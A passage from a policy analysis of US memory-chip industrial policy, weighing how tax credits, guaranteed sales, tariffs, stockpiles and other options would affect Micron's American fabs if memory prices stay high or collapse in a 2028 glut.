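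| $8.00 | $5.50 | $5.85 | Yes |
| $2.30 | −$0.20 | $0.15 | Yes |
| $1.40 | −$1.10 | −$0.75 | No |

At a price of $8.00, the fab is very profitable with or without the credit, so if the cycle is over, the credit mainly rewards the company for choosing an American site. In a mild slump, the credit makes the difference between profit and loss. In a deep slump, the price falls below the fab's cash cost, and the company would save money by stopping production. A fab in Asia with a cash cost of $1.20 would keep running. Micron makes chips in both places, so its newest American fabs could be among the first it slows down, unless they are efficient enough to make up for higher local costs.

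Guaranteed sales would do more to keep such a fab open. If customers had agreed to pay $2.00 for a fifth of its output, the average price in the last row would be $1.52, just above the cash cost. Micron's long-term agreements may already provide this kind of protection, and federal agencies could add to it by signing their own. The government could also make future grants conditional on maintaining minimum production in a slump.

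| Option | If prices stay high | If a glut comes in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and tax credits | Influence where companies build, but pay for much that they would build anyway | Help new fabs in a mild slump, not a deep one |
| Faster permits | Bring new supply forward | Could add to the glut, but let companies wait longer before committing |
| Tariffs on memory | Raise prices while there are few American alternatives | Protect American fabs but deny buyers cheap memory |
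| Priority for critical industries | Helps small buyers at little cost to others | Unnecessary |
| Stockpiles | Expensive to fill | Cheap to fill, and support demand |
| Pooled orders | Give small buyers a better chance of supply | Leave them paying above the market price |
| More production by allies | Adds supply soonest | Makes the glut worse |
| Chinese memory | Adds little to world supply | Gives buyers cheap chips but takes sales from new American fabs |

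The least risky policies are faster permits and a stockpile that the government fills only when prices are low, because neither depends on a correct forecast. Tariffs are the hardest to time, because one imposed in 2027 would raise costs when memory is scarcest, and the fabs it encouraged would open after 2030. The government could instead protect American fabs in a glut by announcing a tariff that applies only when the world price falls below a set level. Even that tariff would protect only sales within the United States, and Micron sells memory worldwide.

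Grants and tax credits are easier to justify as insurance against losing Asian supply than as a cure for high prices, because a war or blockade would cut off Korean and Taiwanese chips whether memory was scarce or plentiful. But that protection has to last, and Wessner told Congress that one-time investments would not be enough. The government should therefore decide before the next slump what it will do if Micron wants to idle a memory fab that taxpayers helped build.
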